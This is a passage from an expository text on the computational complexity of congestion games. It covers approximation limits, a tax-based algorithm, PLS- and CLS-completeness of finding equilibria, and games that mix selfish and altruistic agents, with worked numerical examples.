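It is NP-hard to approximate the social optimum within any factor below ρ, even if every resource has the same delay function. The proof uses games made of blocks in which agents either coordinate perfectly or overlap as if at random. The smallest block has two agents and four resources with delay x. Agent 1 chooses {1, 2} or {1, 3}, and agent 2 chooses {3, 4} or {2, 4}. If both take their first option or both take their second, each resource has one user and the cost is 4. If they take different options, one resource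 has two users and another has none, so the cost is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.

The ratio here is 1.5. In larger blocks with h agents, it is 2 − 1/h, which approaches 2 as h grows. The full construction links many blocks, so an agent's choice in one determines its choices in others. It is NP-hard to tell whether the agents can coordinate in every block or must fail to do so in nearly all of them. An algorithm with an approximation factor below 2 could distinguish these two cases.

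These finite factors are consistent with the "no finite factor" entries of Meyers and Schulz, who allow any weakly convex delay functions. With the delay x − 1, a single user has zero delay, so the denominator of ρ is zero at x = 1 and no finite factor is possible. Adding 1 to every delay reduces the factor to 2. For delays that grow exponentially, ρ is infinite even though no delay is zero.

### An algorithm that reaches the limit

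*In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* also gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose factor is as close to ρ as desired. It simulates selfish agents who pay a tax on each resource in addition to the delay, and it chooses the taxes so that even their worst equilibrium is good enough. The steps are:

1. Let each agent divide itself among its strategies in any proportions, and let v be the resulting fractional load on a resource. Choose the proportions to minimise the sum over resources of p(v) = E[P·d(P)], where P now has mean v. This is a convex program, so standard methods solve it to any desired precision.
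2. Give each resource a new delay f, which includes the tax. Set f(1) = p(v)/v and compute the other values from the rule x·f(x) − v·f(x + 1) = x·d(x) − p(v). If v = 0, there is no tax.
3. Simulate agents that respond to the new delays, and keep the state with the lowest social cost under the original delays.

Because a pure equilibrium may itself be hard to find, the third step can use a correlated equilibrium instead. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a state at random and tells each agent its part, and no agent gains by disobeying. Jiang and Leyton-Brown have a polynomial-time method for computing one that involves only polynomially many states, so the algorithm can check them all. Alternatively, the agents can play repeatedly and adjust their choices by a no-regret rule, which ensures that over many rounds an agent does almost as well on average as it would have with the best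 fixed strategy.

For the delay x, the rule in step 2 gives f(x) = x + v, so the tax is simply the fractional load. In the example of four drivers, road A has delay x and road B always takes 4 minutes. If v drivers use A in the fractional solution, the quantity to minimise is

v² + v + 4(4 − v) = v² − 3v + 16

The minimum is at v = 1.5, so the tax is 1.5 minutes on A and zero on B. With two drivers on each road, the cost per driver, including tax, is 3.5 on A and 4 on B. A driver who moved from B to A would face a cost of 4.5. With three drivers on A, each would face a cost of 4.5 and prefer B. The only stable split is two and two, which is the optimum, with a total cost of 12 before tax.

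The proof of the guarantee is short. In an equilibrium of the taxed game, no agent would gain by switching to a strategy drawn at random according to its proportions in the fractional solution. After such a switch, a resource with x users would have at most x + 1. Adding up these conditions over all agents gives

Σ over resources of x·f(x) ≤ Σ over resources of v·f(x + 1)

The difference between the two sides is the social cost minus the sum of p(v), by the rule for f. The social cost is therefore at most the sum of p(v), which is 13.75 in the example. The fractional solution minimises this sum, so its value is no larger than the sum for the loads of a social optimum, which is at most ρ times the optimal cost by the definition of ρ. The same argument works on average for correlated equilibria, so at least one of the states the algorithm checks has a social cost of at most ρ times the optimal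 cost.

With affine delays, the algorithm guarantees a factor of essentially 2, compared with 5/2 for an arbitrary equilibrium without taxes. It also works for network games without listing the routes. The hardness proof, however, produces games with listed strategies, so it does not rule out a better factor for networks.

### Later extensions

Since the algorithm already reaches the limit for general games, later work has addressed related problems. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* applies the algorithm to minimising the potential. The best factors are 1.5 for delays of degree 1, about 2.8 for degree 2, 6.75 for degree 3 and about 19.5 for degree 4, all well below the factors for the social cost. The factor of 1.5 follows from the formula for affine delays, because minimising the potential with delay x is the same as minimising the social cost with delay (x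 + 1)/2, for which ρ = 1 + 0.5/1 = 1.5.

*Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games* (Fischer, Gairing and Paccagnan, 2023) extends both the hardness result and the algorithm to agents with different weights. The best factor for polynomial delays remains the Bell number, but weights can raise it for other delays, such as from 1.5 to 2 for the delay x + 1. The factor rises because, if all agents have the same large weight, the constant 1 becomes negligible and the delay is almost proportional to the load. The paper also shows that an earlier algorithm by Makarychev and Sviridenko, which rounds a fractional solution at random, achieves the best possible factor for weighted games.

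## Finding any equilibrium of selfish agents

If the agents are selfish and any equilibrium will do, there are two ways to find one using Rosenthal's potential. The agents can reduce their own delays one at a time until nobody gains by moving, or a planner can directly compute a state that minimizes the potential. Each method takes polynomial time in some classes of games. In classes where neither does, finding an exact equilibrium is probably intractable, and a planner may have to settle for an approximate one.

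### Letting agents improve one at a time

Every improving move lowers the potential, but possibly by very little. If the delays are whole numbers with fifty digits, the potential could, as far as we have shown, fall by only 1 with each move. A useful bound on the number of moves must not depend on the size of the delays.

Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, get such a bound by sorting all the delays in the game from smallest to largest and replacing each with its rank, where equal delays share a rank. With n agents and m resources, no rank exceeds nm.

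In a singleton game, an agent that moves to a resource with a lower delay also moves to one with a lower rank. The potential computed from ranks is a whole number, so each such move lowers it by at least 1. It is the sum of n terms of at most nm each, so play ends within n²m moves. Ieong and colleagues had already found this bound. For 100 agents and 20 resources, the bound is 200,000 moves, whatever the delays.

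The argument extends to matroid games, such as those in which each agent chooses a spanning tree, if agents always play a best response. This is a strategy with the lowest delay given what the others do. A best response may replace several resources at once, but in a matroid it splits into one-for-one exchanges, none of which raises the delay and at least one of which lowers it. The same is true of the ranks, so play ends after at most n²mr best responses, where r is the largest number of resources in a strategy. The agents may have different matroids, and delays may rise or fall with load.

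The rank potential argument depends on one-for-one exchanges. Suppose an agent swaps a resource with delay 10 for two with delays 4 and 5. Its total delay falls by 1, but if these are the only delays in the game, the ranks sum to 3 before the move and 1 + 2 = 3 after it, so the rank potential doesn't fall.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that the matroid condition is also necessary to guarantee that best responses converge quickly for all delays and all ways of sharing resources among agents. They first discard any strategy that contains another, since an agent never needs it when delays are non-negative. If the remaining strategies aren't the bases of a matroid, some choice of delays makes the agent choose between one resource and a pair of others, as in the example. With suitable delays and shared resources, such agents can be combined into a binary counter. Some sequence of best responses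 takes the counter through all its values, so the number of moves is exponential in the number of bits.

Play may end quickly without matroids if a class of games restricts how the designer can make strategies overlap. Kleer and Schäfer mention a result by Fotakis that best responses quickly reach an equilibrium when agents share an origin and destination in an extension-parallel network. One can build such a network from single links by placing networks in parallel or adding one link in series. Its routes can have different lengths, so they need not be the bases of a matroid.

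### Computing a state of least potential

In a symmetric network game with nondecreasing delays, an equilibrium can be computed without simulating the players' moves. In *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) use minimum-cost flow to find a state of least potential. They replace each edge with unit-capacity copies, one per player, whose costs are the edge's delays at loads 1, 2, and so on.

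In the same games, selfish agents can take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium. Ackermann and colleagues start from a network with different origins and destinations in which every sequence of best responses from a certain state is exponentially long. They add a common origin with an arc to each old origin, and a common destination with an arc from each old destination. Each new arc has no delay for one user and a prohibitive delay for two. If every agent starts on its own pair of new arcs, no agent ever moves to another's, so the sequences of best responses remain exponentially long. The planner's flow algorithm still finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.

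Kleer and Schäfer's two conditions extend the direct method to other games, including matroid games, but not to networks in which agents have different origins and destinations.

### Local search problems

For those networks, the evidence of difficulty comes from the complexity class PLS (polynomial local search), which Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1988. In a PLS problem, each solution has a cost and a set of neighbouring solutions, and the task is to find any solution with no neighbour of lower cost. Three polynomial-time algorithms must exist: one produces a starting solution, one computes the cost of any solution, and one either finds a lower-cost neighbour or confirms that there is none.

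Finding a pure equilibrium fits this definition. The solutions are the states, the cost is the potential, and two states are neighbours if they differ in one agent's strategy. In a network game, a shortest-path search for each agent shows whether any agent can improve.

A PLS problem is PLS-complete if every PLS problem can be translated into it in polynomial time, and each local optimum of the translated problem can be converted back, also in polynomial time, into a local optimum of the original. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would yield one for every PLS problem, but none is known. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete for general congestion games, for symmetric games with arbitrary strategies, and for network games whose players have different origins and destinations.

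PLS-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. If P = NP, every PLS problem is easy. If a PLS problem were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. That equality would mean that every unsolvable instance of an NP problem has a short proof that it is unsolvable. PLS-completeness also concerns the worst games in a class, so typical ones may be easy.

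PLS-completeness alone does not determine how long agents would take to settle. But the translations of Fabrikant and colleagues also preserve the sequences of improving moves, which implies that in each of the three classes, some games have states from which every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long. This holds even if P = NP. Finding an equilibrium that agents can reach through improving moves from a given starting state is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

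### Three agents on a triangle

A simple proof that finding an equilibrium in general congestion games is PLS-complete starts from the local maximum cut problem, which Schäffer and Yannakakis proved PLS-complete in 1991. The input is a graph with weighted edges. A cut puts each node on the left or the right, and its value is the total weight of the edges between the two sides. The task is to find a cut where moving any single node to the other side would not increase the value.

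The graph becomes a congestion game if each node is an agent that chooses a side. Each edge of weight w becomes two resources, one for each side, with delay 0 for one user and w for two. An agent uses the resources on its chosen side for all its edges, so its delay is the total weight of its edges to agents on the same side. Switching sides reduces this delay exactly when it increases the value of the cut, so the equilibria are the locally maximal cuts. Fabrikant and colleagues use this construction for a related problem with groups of three nodes in place of edges.

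Take three agents A, B and C, with weight 3 on the edge between A and B, 2 between A and C, and 1 between B and C. If all three start on the left, play can go as follows.

| Left | Right | Delays of A, B, C | Potential | Value of the cut | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | none | 5, 4, 3 | 6 | 0 | C goes right |
| A, B | C | 3, 3, 0 | 3 | 3 | A goes right |
| B | A, C | 2, 0, 2 | 2 | 4 | C goes back left |
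| B, C | A | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 | None |

C has to move twice, because A's move spoils C's earlier choice. In large graphs with suitable weights, agents can undo one another's choices exponentially many times.

The potential is the total weight of the edges that don't cross the cut, and the social cost is twice that. Finding the social optimum or the state of least potential therefore means finding a maximum cut, which is NP-hard. An equilibrium only has to be a cut that no single vertex can improve by switching sides. In a square whose four edges have weight 1, putting two adjacent corners on each side is an equilibrium, because every corner has one neighbour on its own side and one across. This cut has value 2, while putting opposite corners together would give 4.

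Making the game symmetric doesn't make an equilibrium easier to find. For each agent, Fabrikant and colleagues add a new resource to all of that agent's strategies, with no delay for one user and a very large delay for two or more. They then let every agent choose from the combined list of strategies. In equilibrium, exactly one agent plays a strategy from each original list.

### From cuts to road networks

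In a road network, an agent's choices must be paths, and agents might find unintended routes that mix parts of two strategies. Fabrikant and colleagues needed a long proof to exclude these routes. Ackermann and colleagues give a much shorter proof in two steps.

The first step changes the game so that agents interact in only one of their two strategies. An agent can stay out or go in. If it stays out, its delay is fixed at half the total weight of its edges. If it goes in, its delay is the weight of its edges to other agents that are in. Going in is better exactly when those edges have less than half the agent's total edge weight, so the equilibria are again the locally maximal cuts.

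The second step represents this game as a square grid of one-way roads, with one row and one column per agent. Agent i enters at the left of row i, drives right to column i and then down to the bottom. Any two such routes meet at exactly one crossing, and the delay there depends on the weight of the edge between the two agents. Horizontal roads are slower in lower rows, so no agent gains by turning down early. A direct road from each agent's origin to its destination corresponds to staying out.

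The proof also works for two-way roads, with adjusted delays. Ackermann and colleagues use a similar grid for a game in which each agent builds a spanning tree on a few nodes of a communication network. Each edge of the tree stands for a fixed path of physical links. Each agent on its own faces an ordinary spanning tree problem, but the shared resources are the physical links, so the strategies don't form a matroid over the resources. Finding an equilibrium of this game is PLS-complete.

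### Mixed equilibria

Allowing agents to randomise might make the search easier, because every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one and there may be many others. In general games, finding a mixed equilibrium is complete for PPAD, a class of problems whose solutions exist by a fixed-point argument. In congestion games, the potential function also guarantees a solution, so the problem lies in both PPAD and PLS.

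Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced the class CLS, for continuous local search, in 2011 to study such problems. A solution to a CLS problem is a point in a continuous region where small steps no longer noticeably lower a given function. Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) that CLS contains exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS. These are also the problems that gradient descent on a bounded region can solve, though it may need exponentially many steps.

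In *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete for congestion games whose descriptions list every strategy. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore solve every CLS problem in polynomial time, which would contradict some standard assumptions in cryptography. Every CLS problem is also in PLS, so mixed equilibria could be easy to find even if pure ones are not.

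Their proof has to ensure that the problem stays hard when agents randomise. It starts from a function on a square and two teams that each choose a point. The teams share a payoff that falls with the squared distance between the two points and includes a small term for the function's value. The best reply to a team that randomises is a point close to that team's average choice, so in equilibrium both teams choose points within the same tiny neighbourhood. The function's slope is almost constant there, so some agent gains by moving along the slope unless it is close to zero or the edge of the square blocks the move.

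The rest of the proof replaces each continuous choice with many agents that choose one binary digit each, and adds agents that compute the function step by step. The payoffs in the final game depend on five agents at a time. Each combination of five agents' actions has its own resource, which yields a payoff only if all five agents use it.

Such resources don't form paths in a common network, so the result didn't settle the case of network games, which had been open since at least 2006. In September 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete for network games too, even if every delay is proportional to the load and the network has no directed cycles.

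The proof starts from a CLS-complete problem about quadratic functions of variables between 0 and 1. The task is to find a point where the function doesn't slope downward in any direction a variable can move. The goal is to turn the function into a game in which agents interact in pairs and each variable is an agent's probability of choosing one of two actions. Expected payoffs in such a game contain products of two agents' probabilities but never the square of one, so the proof must remove the squares.

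An obvious remedy is to use two copies of each variable and replace z² with the product xy. The function z² − z, whose only solution is z = 1/2, then becomes xy − (x + y)/2. The new function has the solution x = y = 1/2, but it also has the solution x = 1, y = 0, where the copies differ and neither value solves the original problem.

Anagnostides and colleagues solve this by adding a second way to extract a solution. They lay a fine grid over the region and look for a grid point that no single step improves. This is a PLS problem, so it reduces to local maximum cut. They then combine the two-copy function and the cut problem into one function, with control variables for each node of the cut. If some control variable lies strictly between 0 and 1 at a solution, the associated copies agree and solve the original problem. If all the control variables are 0 or 1, they describe a locally maximal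 cut, which translates back into a solution to the original problem.

The final step turns the pairwise game into a road network, using a version of Ackermann and colleagues' grid that the language model GPT 6.0 Astra helped to adapt. The grid needs some roads with a constant delay z, but the theorem allows only delays proportional to the load. The proof therefore adds to each such road K agents who have no other route, and sets the delay to z/(K + 1) times the number of users. With one other traveller on the road, the delay is exactly z, and if K is large, a few more barely change it.

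### Approximate equilibria

In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can cut its delay by more than a fraction ε if it alone switches strategy. With ε = 0.1, for example, agents ignore any saving of 10 percent or less.

For any PLS problem, general methods can quickly find a state where no move lowers the potential by more than a small fraction, but Fabrikant and colleagues point out that such a state need not be an approximate equilibrium. If the potential is 1,000 and an agent could reduce its delay from 10 to 1, the move would lower the potential by less than 1 percent but the agent's delay by 90 percent.

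Chien and Sinclair, in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, show that symmetric games avoid this problem if delays never fall and one more user never multiplies the delay on a resource by more than a constant α. For delays of the form ax + b with non-negative a and b, α = 2 is enough. When the agent with the largest relative gain always moves next, no other agent's current delay is more than α times the mover's delay before the move. Any other agent could copy the mover's new strategy at no more than α times the mover's new delay, so an agent whose current delay exceeded this bound would have a larger relative gain and would have moved instead.

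The mover's delay is thus at least 1/(αn) of the potential, so its move lowers the potential by at least a fraction ε/(αn). If the delays are whole numbers and no agent's delay exceeds C, play reaches an ε-equilibrium within about (αn/ε)·ln(nC) moves. For 100 agents with α = 2, ε = 0.1 and C = 1,000, that is about 23,000 moves. A similar bound holds for any order of moves in which each agent regularly gets a turn.

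Finding an exact equilibrium is still PLS-complete for symmetric games with α = 2. The limit on jumps is also essential to Chien and Sinclair's result, because the private resources that make any game symmetric have delays that jump without limit. The result still holds if a fixed number of resources exceed the limit.

Equilibria are harder to find in asymmetric games. Skopalik and Vöcking proved in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (2008) that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete in general. They also found games with limited jumps in which some states are exponentially many moves away from every approximate equilibrium. For linear delays, Caragiannis and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm in 2011 that controls which agents may move and when. It finds a state where no agent can cut its delay by much more than half.

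### Total delay can fall long before play settles

*Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games* (Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues) proves that agents in asymmetric games with limited jumps can reach a low total delay quickly, even if they take exponentially long to reach an approximate equilibrium. For linear delays, the total delay after polynomially many moves is at most about 2.5 times the optimum, the same guarantee as for an exact equilibrium. The result requires that each agent regularly gets a turn and ignores savings below a small fixed percentage.

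The proof rests on an inequality that holds in every state when delays are linear:

social cost ≤ 2.5 · (optimal social cost) + 2G

Here G is the sum of what each agent could save by switching alone. If the social cost is well above 2.5 times the optimum, G must be a substantial share of the social cost. Some agent can then save a substantial amount by switching, which lowers the potential by a noticeable fraction. Only polynomially many such moves can occur before the potential reaches its minimum. When the social cost is low, the agents that still want to move may have such short delays that their moves hardly affect the total, and they can keep moving for exponentially many steps.

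The social cost can rise again afterwards, but with linear delays it always lies between the potential and twice the potential, and the potential only falls. So once the social cost has fallen to about 2.5 times the optimum, it never exceeds about 5 times the optimum.

The guarantee fails if agents respond to every saving, however small. Awerbuch and colleagues construct a game with linear delays in which, after exponentially many best responses, the total delay is still at least on the order of √n/log n times the optimum. Many of the agents have a much faster alternative, but whenever one of them gets a turn, about √n others have just switched to it.

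## Where the optimum is easy and equilibrium questions are hard

When all agents share an origin and a destination and delays are weakly convex, minimum-cost flow finds both a social optimum and an equilibrium. But finding the best equilibrium in the same networks is NP-hard, even with three agents and linear delays. If some agents in these networks are altruists, just deciding whether an equilibrium exists can be NP-hard.

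### Three egoists and a bypass

Hoefer and Skopalik prove the result on best equilibria by a reduction from Partition, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to half the total. Their network is a chain of stages, one for each number. The stage for the number a_i has a fast arc with delay a_i·x and a slow arc with delay 2a_i·x. A bypass from the start of the chain to its end has delay (3/4)·a·x, where a is the sum of the numbers. Three egoists travel from the start to the end.

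The lists 1, 2, 3 and 1, 1, 4 both sum to 6. In both games the bypass has delay 4.5x, and the least social cost depends on the number of agents on the bypass as follows.

| Agents on the bypass | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least social cost | 36 | 22.5 | 24 | 40.5 |

At the optimum, one agent takes the bypass and two take the chain, with one agent on each arc. The flow algorithm finds these loads, and the social cost is 22.5 however the two agents divide the chain's arcs between them.

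Whether the state is stable depends on how the two agents divide the fast and slow arcs. An agent's cost in the chain is 6, plus a_i for each stage i where it has the slow arc. The two agents' costs add up to 18, and either agent could switch to the bypass at a cost of 9. The state is therefore stable only if each agent's cost is exactly 9, so the a_i at each agent's slow stages must add up to 3.

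With the list 1, 2, 3, the optimum is an equilibrium when one agent in the chain takes the slow arcs at stages 1 and 2 and the other takes the slow arc at stage 3. Their delays are 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 and 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. Neither gains by switching arcs within the chain, because joining the other agent on a fast arc gives the same delay as using the slow arc alone. The agent on the bypass has a delay of 4.5, which would rise to 12 in the chain.

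With the list 1, 1, 4, the agent with the slow arc at the last stage has a total delay of at least 1 + 1 + 8 = 10 and switches to the bypass, so no optimum is an equilibrium. In general, an optimum that is also an equilibrium exists exactly when the Partition problem has a solution. A chain of forty stages has 2^39 divisions, about 550 billion, all with the same loads.

Every game of this kind has a second type of equilibrium that is easy to find. Two agents use the bypass, with a delay of 9 each, and the third has all the fast arcs to itself, with a delay of 6, for a social cost of 24. Agents reach this equilibrium if they arrive one at a time and each takes the route that is quickest then. The flow algorithm for equilibria also finds it, because this state has a potential of 19.5, compared with 22.5 at the optimum. The algorithm therefore misses the best equilibrium for the list 1, 2, 3.

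No other equilibria are possible. If nobody used the bypass, someone would move to it, and if all three agents used it, someone would leave. If one agent used it and the other two shared an arc, those two would have a total cost above 18, so at least one would have a cost above 9 and leave. The best equilibrium therefore has cost 3.75a or 4a, depending on the answer to the Partition instance. Approximating it closely is also hard, because a polynomial-time algorithm that always returned an equilibrium with cost less than 16/15 of the minimum would solve Partition.

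Partition is hard only when the numbers have many digits, but Hoefer and Skopalik remark that a similar reduction from 3-Partition removes this limitation if the number of agents may vary.

### Best and worst equilibria in simple networks

In *How to find Nash equilibria with extreme total latency*, Sperber (2009) determined how simple a network must be for the best and worst equilibria to be easy to find. Hoefer and Skopalik's network is series-parallel, so one can build it from single arcs by joining networks end to end or side by side. Extension-parallel networks are a narrower class: when one joins two networks end to end, one of them must be a single arc. All agents share an origin and a destination, and an arc's delay never falls as more agents use it.

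| Network | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension-parallel | Easy if delays strictly increase | Easy |
| Series-parallel | Easy for two agents, NP-hard for three or more | NP-hard for two or more |
| Any network without directed cycles | NP-hard for three or more | NP-hard for two agents, even with small numbers |

In the easy cases, a greedy algorithm finds the best or worst equilibrium by placing agents one at a time on a route that is currently quickest. When routes tie, it picks the one that adds the least to the total delay to find the best equilibrium, or the most to find the worst. For example, suppose two agents choose between roads with delays x and 2x, where x is the number of agents on the road. The first agent takes the road with delay x. The second would then have a delay of 2 on either road, but would add 3 to the total delay by joining the first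 agent and only 2 by taking the other road. Both choices give equilibria, with total delays of 4 and 3 respectively.

Sperber shows that the rule for finding the best equilibrium can fail if a delay stays flat as the load grows. Suppose nine agents choose among five roads. One road has delay 3 for a single user and 6 for two or more, and the other four have delay 2x + 2. After five agents have taken one road each, a sixth would have delay 6 on any road. It would add 9 to the social cost on the flat road and 8 on any other, so the algorithm puts the last four agents on the other roads, for a social cost of 51. Putting five agents on the flat road and one on each of the others is also an equilibrium, and it has a social cost of 46 because each agent after the second adds 6 on the flat road. The dynamic program for parallel resources finds this equilibrium because it compares totals instead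 of single steps.

For the best equilibrium in series-parallel networks, Sperber uses a construction close to Hoefer and Skopalik's, with a chain of paired arcs, a bypass and three agents. With a slower bypass, the worst equilibrium is hard to find even for two agents. If the delays of all the arcs in the chain at load 1 sum to 2B, the bypass has delay Bx at load x. When the arcs can be divided into two routes of equal delay, both agents can use the chain in equilibrium, each with delay B. When they can't, two agents in the chain would have unequal delays, and the one with delay above B would switch to the bypass. The other agent would then take the fastest arcs and have a delay below B, so every equilibrium has a total delay below 2B.

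In general directed acyclic networks, the worst equilibrium depends on whether one agent can block another. Sperber gives the arcs delays such that every route has the same delay L when nobody shares it, and adds a direct arc with delay (L + ½)x. An agent on the direct arc can reduce its delay by ½ by switching to a route that shares no arc with the other agent's route. It stays only if the other agent's route shares an arc with every possible route, since sharing an arc adds at least 1 to the delay. An equilibrium with a social cost of 2L + ½ therefore exists exactly when some route shares an arc with every other route, and deciding whether such a route exists is NP-complete.

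The pattern changes if social cost is the longest delay of any agent instead of the total delay. Sperber cites work by Gassner and colleagues showing that on series-parallel networks, the worst equilibrium by this measure is easy to find and the best is hard to find.

### Egoists and an altruist who never settle

An equilibrium can fail to exist only if agents have different altruism levels. If they all have the same level β, the function (1 − β)Φ + βc is a potential for any delays, where Φ is Rosenthal's potential and c is the social cost. This includes the cases where all agents are egoists (β = 0) or all are altruists (β = 1).

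The earlier game of three egoists and one altruist on two identical resources with delays 4, 8, 9 and 11 has no equilibrium, but its optimum is easy to find by comparing total delays. The total delay on a resource with one, two, three or four users is 4, 16, 27 or 44, respectively. The social cost is therefore 44 if all four users share one resource, 27 + 4 = 31 if three do, and 16 + 16 = 32 if they split evenly, so the optimum is 31.

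The agents never settle because the altruist's marginal delay falls from 12 to 11 when a resource gains a third user. If delays are weakly convex, neither delays nor marginal delays fall as load increases. Hoefer and Skopalik note that matroid games then have an equilibrium for any mix of altruism levels. Earlier results by Milchtaich and by Ackermann and colleagues, on games in which each agent has its own delay functions, give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one.

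### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

Hoefer and Skopalik prove that deciding whether a mixed population has an equilibrium is NP-complete when each agent chooses one resource from its own list. Their proof uses concave delays, so each additional user of a resource raises its delay by no more than the previous one did.

The proof starts from 3SAT. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the question is whether some choice of truth values satisfies all of them. Each variable may appear at most twice in its true form and twice in its false form. The corresponding game has these parts:

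- Each variable has a "true" resource and a "false" resource, both with delay 9x. An egoist for that variable chooses one of them or an escape resource, which has delay 7x + 3 and is open to all variable agents.
- Each clause has an egoist that must use the opposite resource of one of its conditions. For the condition "x is true", this is the "false" resource of x, which is free of x's own agent if x is true.
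- Three further egoists choose between two resources with delays 4, 8 and 9 at loads 1, 2 and 3, as in the game that never settles.
- One altruist chooses between these two resources and the escape resource.

If the formula has a solution, every variable agent takes the resource for its truth value and every clause agent finds a resource without a variable agent. The altruist uses the escape resource alone, where its marginal delay is 10. Joining the three egoists would add at least 11 to the social cost, so it stays. A variable agent also stays, because its delay is 9 and would be 17 on the escape resource. Two of the three egoists share one resource and the third uses another, and no agent gains by moving.

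If the formula has no solution, some clause agent must share a resource with a variable agent unless a variable agent has already left. Sharing gives a delay of 18, but the delay on the escape resource is at most 17 with the altruist there, so in any equilibrium at least one variable agent would be on the escape resource. The altruist's marginal delay there would then be at least 24, so it would join the three egoists, and those four agents would never reach a stable state.

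The optimum of these games is easy to compute because only the two resources shared by the altruist and the three egoists have decreasing marginal delays. One can try all 24 placements of these four agents and, for each one, solve the remaining game by the greedy method for matroids, since its delays are weakly convex.

In the class as a whole, however, computing the optimum is NP-hard too. A variation on Meyers and Schulz's proof for agents who share fixed costs shows this, using the problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. Each set becomes a resource with a delay of 1 if it has one user and 2 per user if it has more. Each resource has one resident agent that can use only that resource, and each item becomes an agent that may choose any set containing it. With n items and m sets, the social cost is m + 2n plus the number of sets that the items use, so minimising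 it means finding the smallest cover.

### The best equilibrium when agents have different lists

Equilibrium questions can be similarly hard in games without altruists. In *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues (2018) study games in which one agent commits to a resource before the others choose. They prove that, when agents can have different sets of available resources, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the leader's lowest possible cost within any polynomial factor, unless P = NP. The result holds even if costs rise with load and the leader has only one available resource, so it also applies to finding the equilibrium that is best for a given agent in a game without a leader.

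A small change to the 3SAT game gives a similar but weaker result for the social cost. The new game keeps the variable and clause agents but replaces the altruist and its three companions with one egoist. This egoist can choose either the escape resource or a crowded resource that K other agents must use. The crowded resource has zero delay for K users and a delay of 16 for K + 1.

If the formula has a solution, there is an equilibrium in which the new egoist is alone on the escape resource and has cost 10. Its presence keeps the variable agents away, and the K agents have cost 0. If the formula has no solution, some variable agent would always join the new egoist on the escape resource, and both would have cost at least 17. The new egoist therefore prefers the crowded resource, where its cost is 16, and the K agents then have cost 16 each.

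The best equilibrium therefore has a social cost of at least 16(K + 1) if the formula has no solution. If the formula has one, the best equilibrium's social cost is at most an amount that doesn't depend on K. For any constant factor, a large enough K makes the two cases differ by more than that factor. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an equilibrium whose social cost is within a constant factor of the best one's. The optimum of these games is easy to compute because all the delays are weakly convex. Some equilibrium is also easy to find, since improving moves reach one quickly when each agent chooses a single resource.

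### Mixed populations in networks

In networks, weak convexity no longer guarantees that a mixed population has an equilibrium. Hoefer and Skopalik prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even if all agents have the same origin and destination and every delay function is constant, linear or quadratic. Minimum-cost flow still computes the social optimum in these games.

The core of the network consists of two roads, P with delay 2.4x² and Q with delay x². Two egoists always use Q. A third egoist can use either both P and Q or an outside road with delay 18.5. An altruist can use Q, or P followed by a road with delay 17.

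| Third egoist | Altruist | Third egoist's delay | Social cost | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P and Q | Q | 18.4 | 66.4 | Altruist to P, reducing the social cost to 63.2 |
| P and Q | P | 18.6 | 63.2 | Egoist to the outside road, reducing its delay to 18.5 |
| Outside road | P | 18.5 | 45.9 | Altruist to Q, reducing the social cost to 45.5 |
| Outside road | Q | 18.5 | 45.5 | Egoist to P and Q, reducing its delay to 18.4 |

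The last move lowers the egoist's cost by only 0.1 but raises the social cost by 20.9. The state with the lowest social cost among these four is therefore unstable, and the agents repeat the cycle forever.

The reduction gives the third egoist one more route, made up of a road with delay 2 followed by the escape road from the 3SAT game. If no variable agent is on the escape road, this route has a total delay of 2 + 10 = 12, so the egoist takes it and the altruist settles on Q. If a variable agent is on the escape road, the total delay is at least 19, so the egoist returns to the other two routes and the cycle starts. An equilibrium exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

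So far the agents have different origins and destinations. To make the network symmetric, Hoefer and Skopalik add a common origin and a common destination, connected to the old ones by arcs with very large delays. The egoists share an entrance whose delay is proportional to its load, and the altruist has a separate entrance with a large constant delay. Egoists consider only their own delay, so they take the shared entrance, which is slightly quicker. The altruist takes the other one because joining the shared entrance would also slow all the egoists. The arcs from the shared entrance to the old origins become too slow if two egoists use the same one, so the egoists spread out over the old origins.

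### Why affine delays always allow an equilibrium

A congestion game in which every delay has the form ax + b has an equilibrium for any mix of altruism levels among its players. Hoefer and Skopalik prove this by combining Rosenthal's potential with the social cost.

For a resource with load n, the contribution to the social cost is an² + bn, and the contribution to the potential is an(n + 1)/2 + bn. The second equals half the first plus n(a + b)/2. The quantity a + b is the delay of the resource with a single user. Let D(S_i) be the sum of these single-user delays over the resources in agent i's strategy. Adding up over all resources gives

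Φ(S) = ½·c(S) + ½·Σ over agents i of D(S_i)

Suppose that agent i, with altruism level β_i, changes its strategy. Write Δc for the change in the social cost and ΔD for the change in D(S_i). The other agents' terms stay the same. By Rosenthal's theorem, the agent's own delay changes by as much as Φ, which is ½Δc + ½ΔD. The agent weighs its own delay by 1 − β_i and the social cost by β_i, so its individual cost changes by

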